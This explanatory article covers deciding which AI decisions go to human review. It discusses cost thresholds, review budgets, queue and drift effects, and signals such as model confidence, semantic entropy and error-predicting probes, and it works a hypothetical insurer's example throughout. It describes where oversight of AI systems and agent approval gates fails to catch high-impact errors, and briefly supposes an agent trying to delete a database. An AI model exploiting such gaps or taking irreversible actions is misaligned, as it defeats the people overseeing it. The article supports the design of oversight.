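# Predicting which AI decisions need human review, and the high-impact errors such prediction misses

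## What it means to route AI decisions to human review

Routing AI decisions to human review means choosing which of an AI system's decisions a person will check. Organisations do this because they cannot check them all. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review on running machine learning in live products, finds that continuous manual checking raises costs and mental workload, and that reviewers differ in what they accept as correct. It calls for "selective human oversight" and lists as open questions which cases should come first and who should review them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a design for software built around AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step), warns that reviewers' judgement gets worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

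The main reason to involve people is that AI systems make mistakes, and a person with more context can catch some of them. Someone also has to be accountable for a decision, and *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) warns that the wrong party can be blamed when nobody has settled who is responsible. EU law also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679, Article 22*, 2016). This right is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Contracts, specific laws and a person's express consent can justify exceptions, but the organisation must then provide safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*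 explains. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. That duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set its start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I.

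A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a person is involved in the process. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose scores banks use in loan decisions. The court treated the score itself as the automated decision because the bank drew "strongly" on it and a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. A reviewer who confirms whatever the system proposes may be in much the same position as that bank. Article 22 could still change. EU governments agreed a negotiating position on GDPR amendments on 21 October 2026, but Parliament has yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an earlier draft compromise among the governments had dropped a proposal to weaken the article.

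### One claim, from decision to record

A hypothetical insurer uses AI to settle home insurance claims. A customer reports water damage and sends photographs and a plumber's bill. The decision system (the AI model or agent whose outputs may need checking) proposes refusing the claim because the policy excludes slow leaks.

Before the letter goes out, the case passes through the router, the model or rule that determines whether a person reviews each output. This insurer's router is a second model that estimates the probability that the refusal is wrong and sends the claim to a person if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The reviewer, an experienced claims handler, reads the plumber's bill, sees that the pipe burst overnight, and changes the refusal to a payment. The insurer then logs a correction, which is one kind of oversight outcome. The term also covers the reviewer's approvals and rejections,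 and later events such as an appeal or an incident. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for company AI systems, recommends feeding these outcomes back into the organisation's evaluation data.

If the estimate had fallen below the threshold, the insurer would have sent the letter without human review. It would have learned of its mistake only if the customer appealed, because the records don't show an error when a customer gives up. The insurer therefore gets a reviewer's judgment on the claims it sends to review, but no feedback on whether it decided most of the others correctly.

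The router must act at the point where a proposed action would take effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to find the decision that "transfers authority from proposed work to an external effect", such as merging code, changing data or contacting a customer, and to name the person who owns it. Without an owner, nobody is accountable for the verdict on an escalated case. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with agents in companies, analyses a router that acts after the agent finishes. A threshold on some signal determines whether the organisation accepts the result or sends it to a person. Changing the threshold doesn't alter the finished work, so a company can compare many thresholds on one set of finished cases. That comparison is harder with a router that interrupts an agent halfway, but such a router can stop a harmful step that a final check would find only afterwards.

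### Three arrangements that look alike

The insurer's router is separate from the decision system and picks which cases people review. In *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues describe this kind of routing as a gating function, which equals 0 when the machine handles a case and 1 when the case goes to the human. Without the router, nobody at the insurer would look at any claim before the letter went out, so every error the router sends to a reviewer is a gain.

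Alternatively, the decision system itself can request human input. The claims model might stop at the water-damage file and send a handler a question about whether the policy covers burst pipes. *Agent-Native Applications* describes agents that pause in this way to resolve an ambiguity before they start on the wrong task. But these requests depend on the system's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the model misinterprets the policy and assigns its interpretation a high probability, it will not send the question, and Punzi and colleagues point out that classical training methods tend to produce this kind of overconfidence. A separate router can use information that the decision system lacks, although two models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

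The third arrangement replaces a human approver with a second model. Coding agents, which write and run software, have commonly asked their users to approve commands before running them. An approval gate, such as those in Claude Code and Codex, checks each proposed action first and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. The mechanism is close to the insurer's router, but the router gave staff 5% of claims to review when they had previously seen none, while the gate shows programmers only a few of the requests they used to see. An error that gets past the gate is therefore one that a person previously had a chance to stop. How much protection is lost depends on how carefully people were reading the requests, and it may be very little if they were clicking through dozens of prompts an hour.

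*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard terms: a person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. These terms describe the person's role, but they don't specify who picks the exceptions or whether people used to see more of the decisions.

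### From rejected characters to blocked commands

The field began with classifiers that were allowed to give no answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow, though Chow's rule is usually dated to his 1970 paper. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a smaller penalty *c*, the classifier should answer only when the probability that its best guess is correct exceeds 1 − *c*. Below that point, guessing has a higher expected penalty than refusing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case *c* = 0.2, where the classifier answers whenever the probability is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%.

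*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two situations in which a classifier may have good reason to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous case falls between two possible answers. A novel case looks unlike anything in the training data, and a model can be confidently wrong about it.

It is often hard to set a penalty for each case the machine declines to answer. Punzi and colleagues credit Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv with a version of selective prediction that doesn't need one. The designer fixes the coverage, which is the minimum share of cases the machine must answer, and then minimises the error rate among the cases it answers. An insurer whose staff can check 5% of claims would set coverage at 95%.

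Neither approach models the person who receives the rejected case. In learning to defer, which grew from work by David Madras and colleagues in 2018, the model also learns from past human decisions so that it can hand over the cases in which the human is likely to be right and the machine wrong. Punzi and colleagues report that Madras's group showed that the older reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which every handover carries the same penalty.

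With the approval gates of 2026, people began reviewing an AI's actions rather than its predictions. Some actions, such as deleting a database, may be impossible to undo, whereas a clerk can correct a wrong label the next morning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that anyone supervising agents needs a record of what the agent did, though a record of predictions would once have been enough.

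### Measuring a router

Suppose a system makes 100 decisions and 10 of them are wrong. The base rate of error is 10%. A router flags 20 decisions for review, and 8 of those are wrong. Its recall, the share of errors it sends to review, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The router misses the other two errors, so its miss rate is 20%. It also flags 12 of the 90 correct decisions, so its false alarm rate is about 13%.

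The base rate of errors has a large effect on how often reviewers find one. If the recall and the false alarm rate stay the same but only 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, the router catches 8 of the errors and also flags 132 correct decisions. Reviewers then find an error in one of every 17 or 18 cases, instead of one in every two or three.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a router assigns a 30% chance of error to each of 50 decisions, about 15 should be wrong. Calibration is separate from recall. If 10 of 100 decisions are wrong, a router that assigns each one a 10% chance of error is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't tell one case from another. A router can also rank cases well but state every probability at double its true value, in which case a threshold on those probabilities sends people far more cases than the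 designer intended.

Recall counts the errors that reach a reviewer, which is more than the number that reviewers put right. *READY or Not* therefore computes the reliability of the whole arrangement from both branches:

reliability = (share accepted × success rate of accepted work) + (share reviewed × success rate of reviewed work)

In the first example, the organisation accepts 80 decisions without review, and 78 of them (97.5%) are right. If reviewers reach the right result in 18 of their 20 cases, reliability is 0.80 × 0.975 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.96, compared with 0.90 without review. The reviewers' 90% success rate depends on which cases the router sends them. Punzi and colleagues raise the possibility that the cases a machine finds hard are also hard for people.

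### The insurer's month

The invented insurer's decision system makes 100,000 claim decisions a month, of which 2,000 are wrong. Most of the errors are ordinary, such as a payment that is somewhat too low or a refusal the customer can get reversed with a phone call. Forty of the errors are high-impact errors, wrong decisions that would cause serious or irreversible harm if nobody stopped them, such as a refusal to pay for emergency housing after a fire. The review budget, the number of cases reviewers can check in the period, is 5,000 a month, and the router uses all of it.

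| Decisions in the month | Total | Sent to review | Passed without review | Share sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 1,960 | 1,790 | 170 | 91.3% |
| High-impact errors | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| All errors | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 98,000 | 3,200 | 94,800 | 3.3% |
| All decisions | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |

By the usual measures, this is a good router. It has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 3.3%, and more than a third of the claims it sends to review contain a real error. If the insurer had picked its 5,000 claims at random, it would have expected to find 100 errors, so the router finds 18 times as many.

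For high-impact errors, recall is 25%. The router catches 10 of the 40, compared with about 2 for a random draw, but 30 customers a month are still left with a seriously harmful decision that no person has read. These misses barely affect overall recall because high-impact errors make up only 2% of all errors. If the router caught the same 1,790 ordinary errors, its overall recall would be 89.5% with none of the 40 caught and 91.5% with all of them caught.

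## Deciding which cases are worth a reviewer's time

The insurer's router ranks claims by the probability that the decision is wrong. That works if every error does the same amount of damage, as Chow's rule assumes. To put that rule in terms of money, suppose that a review costs *c*, a wrong decision costs *w* if it goes out, a correct decision costs nothing, and the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the decision system is right with probability *p*, acting without review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w*. This is less than the cost of a review when:

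*p* > 1 − *c*/*w*

If an error costs 4 times as much as a review, the system should act alone only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If an error costs 50 times as much, the threshold is 98%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that only thresholds set this way minimize expected cost when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. They also tested language models that decide for themselves when to escalate, and found that the models' thresholds differed widely.

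The second proof shows that when a system overstates or understates its probabilities by a constant amount, a larger bias leads to a higher expected cost. The effect of a given bias depends on the cost ratio. At a ratio of 50, the threshold for acting without review is 98%. A system that overstates its probabilities by two points will act alone at a true probability of 96%, where the expected loss is twice the cost of a review. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, and the same system will act alone at 73%, where the expected loss is only 8% more than the cost of a review.

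### Reviewers who make mistakes

If the reviewer corrects only a share *r* of the errors, a review averts *r* × (1 − *p*) × *w* and still costs *c*. The threshold becomes:

*p* > 1 − *c*/(*r* × *w*)

With a reviewer who corrects 80% of errors, the threshold falls from 75% to about 69% at a cost ratio of 4, and from 98% to 97.5% at a ratio of 50. A weaker reviewer should get fewer cases because each review is less likely to correct an error. At a ratio of 4, a reviewer who corrects under a quarter of errors isn't worth consulting on any case. An organisation therefore needs to measure *r* for its own reviewers before it sets a threshold.

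Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a version in which reviewers also choose how long to spend on each draft. Each further minute of review removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk. A draft is worth reviewing if its chance of error exceeds a threshold, which is the cost of a unit of reviewer time divided by the product of the reviewer's effectiveness and the cost of an escaped error. Above that threshold, each doubling of the risk adds the same number of minutes to the ideal review. Every reviewed draft therefore ends up with the same remaining risk, equal to the threshold.

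Reviewers also spoil decisions that were correct. If they do this to a share *s* of correct decisions, at a cost of *v* each time, a review is worthwhile only when:

*r* × (1 − *p*) × *w* > *c* + *s* × *p* × *v*

Even a small *s* matters, because most decisions are correct. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) built *PixSim*, a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix. They assumed that analysts stop 50% to 85% of the frauds they review, depending on the type, and wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments, because they found no public measurements of these rates. If the insurer's reviewers corrected 80% of errors and spoiled 3% of correct decisions, then in 100 randomly chosen claims, 2 of them wrongly decided, they would fix 1.6 errors on average and create 2.9.

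Whether that is a bad trade depends on *v*. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that refusing a legitimate payment does harm worth 50 reais plus 2% of the amount. For a payment of 1,975 reais, the average for an accepted fraud report in 2025, that harm is about 90 reais, while an undetected fraud could cost the victim the whole sum. Because the harms are so unequal, a reviewer can create more errors than they fix and still reduce the total harm.

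### When some errors cost far more than others

The harm from a wrong decision also varies between cases. Claim A is a dispute over a damaged carpet, with a 30% chance that the decision is wrong and $200 at stake. Claim B is a refusal to pay for emergency housing after a fire, with a 1% chance that the decision is wrong and $50,000 at stake. A review costs $20 and corrects a wrong decision 80% of the time.

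For A, the expected harm is $60. Review averts $48 of it, a gain of $28 after the cost of the review. For B, the expected harm is $500, review averts $400, and the gain is $380. A router that sends every claim with an error probability above 5% to a reviewer sends A but not B.

The cost rule handles this correctly if each claim gets its own *w*. The break-even chance of error is then 12.5% for A and 0.05% for B. The insurer should have a person read B even if the system is 99.9% likely to be right, because a small chance of a large loss can outweigh the cost of a review. But if the reviewer wrongly overturns 3% of correct refusals, reviewing B stops being worthwhile once each such mistake costs more than about $12,800.

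Fraud teams, lenders and marketers also have to choose which cases to act on. In *A new perspective on classification*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) measured how much profit such teams lose by ranking cases by probability. The researchers used 14 data sets and assumed that staff could typically handle about 100 cases, with the exact number varying at random. A model trained only to predict outcomes had an average expected profit of 0.21, compared with 0.36 for a model trained to put the highest payoffs first. The first model also had the best average precision, a standard measure of classification quality, so a team that chose its model on that measure would have picked the least profitable of the four compared.

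Two changes contributed to the improvement. Training the ordinary model on costs raised profit to 0.29, and training it instead to rank cases without regard to cost raised profit to 0.25. The comparison omits the simplest remedy, multiplying an ordinary probability by the amount at stake, which might close some of the gap.

Content moderators have often used a different shortcut, sending human reviewers the posts that the model scores as borderline. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) shows that this is efficient only under special conditions, such as when the harm from every type of post is spread equally around its average. Suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm and the other half do 1 unit of good. The average is zero, so the type is exactly borderline, and leaving a post up without review has an expected loss of 0.5. In a second type, 95%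 of posts do 4 units of good and 5% do 36 units of harm. These posts do 2 units of good on average, so the platform should clearly keep them by default. But leaving one up without review has an expected loss of 1.8, so reviewing this type is worth more than three times as much as reviewing the borderline one.

### Estimating the harm

To rank claims this way, the insurer needs an estimate of *w* before anyone has read the file. The amount of money is the easiest part to estimate. In the fraud data that Vanderschueren and colleagues use, a missed fraud costs the amount of the transaction and an investigation costs a fixed 10. Other losses are harder to estimate in advance. Bartolucci and Vivo include correction time, escalation, harm to the customer, legal exposure and audit costs in the loss from an escaped error.

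The number of people affected can matter more than the harm to any one of them. Lykouris and Weng treat a post's harm as building up for as long as the post stays online, at a rate that can be read as the number of views times the harm per view. By that measure, a mildly harmful post with a million viewers can be worse than a severely harmful one with ten. In insurance, the equivalent is a wrong reading of a policy clause that the system applies to thousands of customers.

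An error can be harder to reverse than it appears. In 2025, the recovery scheme for fraud on Pix returned only 9% of the value in accepted fraud reports, even though victims have 80 days to contest a transfer. This was mostly because the money had already left the receiving account. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case in which fraudsters moved 863,000 reais through four layers of transfers in under five hours. Similarly, an insurer that counts wrong refusals as reversible because customers can appeal should check how many customers do appeal.

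A simple estimate multiplies the loss per person by the number of people affected and by the unrecoverable share of the loss. If the loss is uncertain, the insurer can average over the possibilities. Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* describes a similar approach in a study of admissions to a prison-diversion programme in Illinois. The researchers didn't know each person's true risk, so they estimated the probability of each risk class and averaged the costs and savings across the classes.

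The average harm from an error can depend almost entirely on the rarest outcome. If a wrong refusal has a 90% chance of costing a family $1,000 in hotel bills and a 10% chance of costing them $100,000, the average is $10,900, and $10,000 of that comes from the rarer outcome. Past records may not contain the rare outcome. Suppose that one error in 10,000 costs $5 million. These errors add $500 to the average harm per error, but a file of 5,000 past errors has about a 61% chance of containing none of them, in which case an estimate from the file would leave out the whole $500.

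Training a model can also fail when the cases it must detect are rare. Zeimarani and colleagues trained a model to detect fraud that made up 0.0056% of payments. By default, their software stopped training once the model no longer improved on held-back examples. In six of ten runs, it stopped after ten rounds, before the model had learned the signs of fraud, and gave no warning that anything had gone wrong. In those runs, the model had a 60% to 78% chance of scoring a random fraud above a random legitimate payment. With a fixed 200 rounds, that chance averaged about 95%.

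The insurer's high-impact errors are more common than that, at 40 in 100,000 decisions, but its reviewers see only 10 of them a month, so a year of reviews yields 120 examples. A rough estimate of severity is often enough to rank cases. If the true stake in claim B were $10,000 instead of $50,000, review would still avert an expected loss of $80, compared with $48 for claim A. The ranking is more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the router put B's chance of error at 0.1% instead of 1%, the estimated benefit would fall to $40 and B would rank below A. This is one reason organisations may require review of a whole category, such as every refusal of emergency housing, whatever the router's estimate.

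### Spending a fixed budget

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer is always available at cost *c*. But the insurer's reviewers can check only 5,000 claims a month, and many more claims than that might be worth the cost of a review. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how to find illicit massage businesses, describes the general problem, in which each inspection has its own cost and the agency picks the set of inspections with the highest total expected benefit that fits within its capacity.

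Claims review is limited by reviewers' time, so the insurer should rank claims by the expected harm that a review prevents per minute. Suppose claims A and B each take 20 minutes to review, and a third claim, C, for a collapsed roof, takes four hours.

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Expected harm averted | Minutes | Averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $200 | $48 | 20 | $2.40 |
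| B | 1% | $50,000 | $400 | 20 | $20.00 |
| C | 2% | $60,000 | $960 | 240 | $4.00 |

Reviewing C averts the most harm, but in the same four hours a reviewer could read 12 claims like B and avert $4,800. The insurer works down the list until the review time runs out. This can leave a little time unused if the next claim would take too long, but that hardly matters with thousands of short reviews.

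The threshold is now the value per minute of the last claim reviewers have time for. If reviewing that claim averts $3 in losses per minute, A goes out unreviewed, even though reviewing it would have gained $28. Economists call this threshold the shadow price of capacity, and managers can also use it to decide whether to add reviewers. A 20-minute review that costs $20 costs $1 a minute, so at a shadow price of $3, another reviewer would avert losses of about three times what they cost.

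Vanderschueren and colleagues prove that the insurer should put the most valuable cases first even if it doesn't know how many reviewers will turn up. Swapping any two cases in that order would move the more valuable one later in the line, where staff are less likely to reach it.

Ranking by harm can make a router score worse on the usual measures even when it averts more harm. Suppose that the 30 high-impact errors the insurer misses each month lie among 3,000 claims like B, each with a 1% chance of error. To review all 3,000, the insurer must drop 3,000 of the claims it reviews now. If the dropped claims contain ordinary errors at the average rate, about 1,074 of those errors go unreviewed and overall recall falls from 90% to 38%. But if an ordinary error costs $200 and a high-impact error costs $50,000, the harm averted rises from about $690,000 a month to $1.7 million. This gain depends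 on the router being able to identify those 3,000 claims.

Budgets create a further problem if the decisions compete for limited places. In the Illinois study's simulations, which assumed perfect reviewers, a reviewer who overturned a wrong admission freed a place in the programme. If that place went to the next person on the algorithm's list and the algorithm had ranked that person wrongly too, the correction led to a new error.

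### Drift and congestion

The insurer can't sort a month's claims on the first day, because they arrive one at a time. *Non-Parametric Stochastic Sequential Assignment With Random Arrival Times* (2021) studies how an operator with limited capacity can collect the most value from cases that arrive at random. Reviewing one case now may leave no capacity for a worse one this afternoon, so the right threshold for review depends on how busy the reviewers are.

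In 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule for choosing which posts people review. The platform adds a post to the review queue if the loss that review would avoid exceeds the delay it would cause, as estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. When few posts are waiting, reviewers see posts that the rule would otherwise exclude. The rule's average loss exceeds that of an ideal policy with the same reviewers by an amount that grows at most with the square root of the time that posts stay relevant. With automation alone, this gap can grow in direct proportion to that time.

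Demand for review can also jump because the decision system has become less reliable, for instance when a storm brings in claims unlike those it trained on. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model this kind of drift together with a queue. A case goes to a person if the expected cost of automating it exceeds the combined cost of the review and the congestion it adds. They prove that the minimum risk score for review should rise as the backlog grows, and that it should fall during drift if the added risk outweighs the added pressure on the queue.

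The paper then simulates a moderation system that receives 10 tasks a minute. Its five reviewers can each handle 1.2 tasks a minute, or 6 in total, although the paper gives the total as 7.5. During drift, the cost of automating a task doubles.

| Policy | Average cost | Cases waiting or under review | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
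| Adjusts to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Responding to drift barely changed the average cost but nearly halved the rate of severe errors. The much larger gap between the fixed threshold and the other two policies is less informative, because a fixed threshold that used the reviewers properly might have done much better. Wang and Rachev blame the fixed policy's poor result partly on massive queues, but they report an average of 0.22 cases in the system, so the five reviewers were busy at most 4% of the time. Wang and Rachev also assume in their model that reviewers are always right.

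In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a draft needs a higher chance of error to be worth reviewing in a risky period. High-risk drafts become more common and reviews take longer, so the queue makes each minute of attention more valuable. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 20% chance of error is reviewed in the calm period but not in the risky one. This is compatible with Wang and Rachev's seemingly opposite result because the two thresholds apply to different quantities. Wang and Rachev's applies to the system's risk score, and the same score means a greater expected loss during drift. Bartolucci and Vivo's applies to the actual chance of error, which must be higher to justify a review when reviewers are busier.

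Skipping reviews to clear a queue can also lengthen it later. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a review takes half an hour, and 15% of drafts come back because of a missed error. Each repair takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

Adjusting the threshold for review cannot always make up for a shortage of reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-loss fields, shows that a backlog grows without limit if the average number of cases admitted for review exceeds capacity. Wang and Rachev conclude that if the cases too risky to automate outnumber what reviewers can handle on average, the organisation must either let the queue grow forever or automate some of those cases anyway.

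Suppose 4,500 of the insurer's claims need review in a normal month and 7,000 in a month with drift. If one month in ten has drift, the average is 4,750, which is within the budget of 5,000. If one month in four has drift, the average is 5,125 and the backlog grows over the long run. Even in the first case, a single month with drift leaves 2,000 claims unreviewed, and the insurer can clear only 500 of them in each normal month, so some families would wait four months for an answer about emergency housing.

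Overload may also make reviewers less accurate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer of coding agents' actions who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further review. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the router escalated everything, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. The test used only 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult, and the benefit of escalating less follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) includes a similar decline when training the router, so that it accounts for each reviewer's current workload.

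### What happens to cases that wait

A case that waits too long for review may be decided by default. On Pix, a bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. In a simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, a payment not reviewed in that time goes through and cannot be reversed. When analysts were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the payments flagged by a fixed rule went through unreviewed. Matching shifts to when payments arrive cut this to 2% without adding working hours.

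The best rule also depended on the size of the team. With six analysts, a fixed rule did better than one that raised its threshold as the queue grew, but with three analysts it did no better. The fixed rule also blocked the most suspicious payments without using analyst time, so the comparison didn't test the thresholds alone.

*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, treats escalation as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone. The organisation must then add staff, escalate fewer cases, ban the type of action, or deny the action by default when no reviewer is free in time. *SARC* requires denial by default as a fallback, because a system that allows actions by default has no human check when it is busiest.

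Blocking an action by default works well when an agent tries to delete a database, because the data stays in place. It works less well for the insurer, where the proposed action is often to refuse a claim. If the router holds back the letter about claim B, the family still has no money for a hotel. The insurer could instead pay for a week's accommodation while the claim waits for review. This would prevent much of the harm if the refusal was wrong, and would cost only a little if it was right.

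## The signals a router reads

The insurer can rank its claims by expected harm only if it can estimate the chance that each decision is wrong. Several signals can supply that estimate. A useful signal is calibrated and ranks cases well. Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that the signal rates a random wrong decision as riskier than a random right one. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Developers can often fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores with a simple formula, but this doesn't improve the ranking.

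### The decision system's own probabilities

A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the claims model scores refusal 4.6 points above payment, the standard conversion gives refusal a probability of 99%, and the router can treat the other 1% as the chance of error. This signal requires no extra computation and identifies claims for which two answers score almost equally. But a model may be right far less often than its probabilities imply.

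Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides every raw score by the same number, chosen so that the probabilities fit the results on cases held out of training. If that number is 2, the gap of 4.6 shrinks to 2.3 and the 99% becomes 91%. When there are only two possible answers, this never changes how the claims rank by certainty, so a router that always sends the 5,000 least certain claims to review would pick the same ones. Recalibration matters when the router compares the probability with a fixed threshold or multiplies it by the money at stake.

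A language model gives a probability for each token, a word or part of a word, so developers have to choose which token the router reads. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much can depend on such details. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations that differed in, for example, whether the prompt contained examples or asked for reasoning. Their accuracy against human coding was similar, between 68.2% and 70.3%. She then applied a hypothetical rule that sent an output to a person if no topic code had a probability of at least 0.99 at one selected token.

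The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. With the default prompt, it flagged 36%, including about two-thirds of the labels that differed from the human coding. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it flagged at most 11 outputs, although about 378 labels differed. In that configuration, the selected token could come before the final answer, so the score may not have described the answer. Yorke did not observe any reviewers, and some of the human labels are debatable. But a public body that changed its prompt and kept its threshold could go from reviewing a third of its outputs to reviewing almost none, and might not notice because accuracy would hardly change.

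### Stated confidence

A router can also ask a language model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, even when the model's owner keeps the underlying probabilities private. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) criticizes this method because the rating is more generated text, and the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right.

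In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in a preregistered study. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence on average, while the true chance was under 10%. This pattern is a problem for a router because confidence is most inflated where errors are most common.

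Models also differ greatly in how reliably they state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and computed the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, scored 0.367. An insurer therefore can't assume that a newer model states its confidence more reliably than the one it replaces.

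Training can make a model's stated confidence more useful for predicting errors. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's errors came with low stated confidence after calibration training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning has trouble correcting a model that starts out stating nearly the same confidence every time, because the model rarely tries other values. The proposed remedy first uses the model's results on repeated attempts to teach it a wider range of values, and it improved both calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that blocking certain short phrases in a model's reasoning also improved the calibration of its confidence.

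### Disagreement between runs and between models

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a router can run the same case several times and compare the answers. If the claims model refuses a claim in eight runs and pays it in seven, the claim deserves a closer look. For longer answers, semantic entropy groups the responses by meaning and computes −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of responses in each group. The result is zero when every response means the same thing and rises as the responses spread across groups. A drawback is that 15 extra runs require about 15 times as much computation as a single run.

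This method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question from four open models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between runs, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that stayed the same. The second result is almost true by definition, because a repeated error leaves no disagreement to measure. More worryingly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer varying errors, while the number of repeated errors held steady or rose slightly. Disagreement could therefore reveal a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

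A different model is more likely to disagree. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Changing the prompt is a weaker check. Yorke's eight configurations all used GPT-4o and agreed on 908 questions, but 191 of those unanimous labels differed from the human coding.

Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, most of which were irrelevant to any given question. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43, or 0.21 under a provisional regrading. But the correlation counts any two wrong answers as a shared failure, even if the answers differ. If one model misreads a contract date as March and another as June, a router that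 compares the answers will still flag the case.

### Novelty and stakes

A router can measure how far a case lies from the decision system's training data. A common approach is to represent each case's content as a list of numbers, then compute its distance to the nearest training examples. This addresses the novel cases that Hendrickx and colleagues warn about. The insurer's first landslide claims, for example, would stand out even if the model were sure about each one. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* notes that a model's assessment of its own answers becomes less reliable when the data changes, so distance is most useful in those cases.

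Distance does not reliably indicate error, however. A new photo format could make thousands of ordinary claims look unusual. And if the model misreads a clause in the insurer's most popular policy, the claims it gets wrong will look familiar.

The router can take facts about the stakes, such as the amount and type of claim, from the case file. These facts indicate how harmful an error would be rather than how likely it is. UK government guidance that Yorke reviews describes sending both sensitive and uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. A model's overconfidence doesn't distort facts about the stakes, but missing or badly recorded data does. If the claims form has no field for emergency housing, refusing $50,000 of help may look like a routine dispute over hotel receipts.

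### Classifiers that predict errors

An organisation with records of past errors can train a separate classifier to predict new ones. The classifier can combine all the signals above and learn which matter for which cases. It can also use information from inside the decision system. Tan and colleagues trained probes, small neural networks that predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer is wrong. On repeated errors, where semantic entropy was close to chance, the probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86. This fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the researchers trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, so an insurer's classifier will probably weaken when the insurer starts selling a new type of policy.

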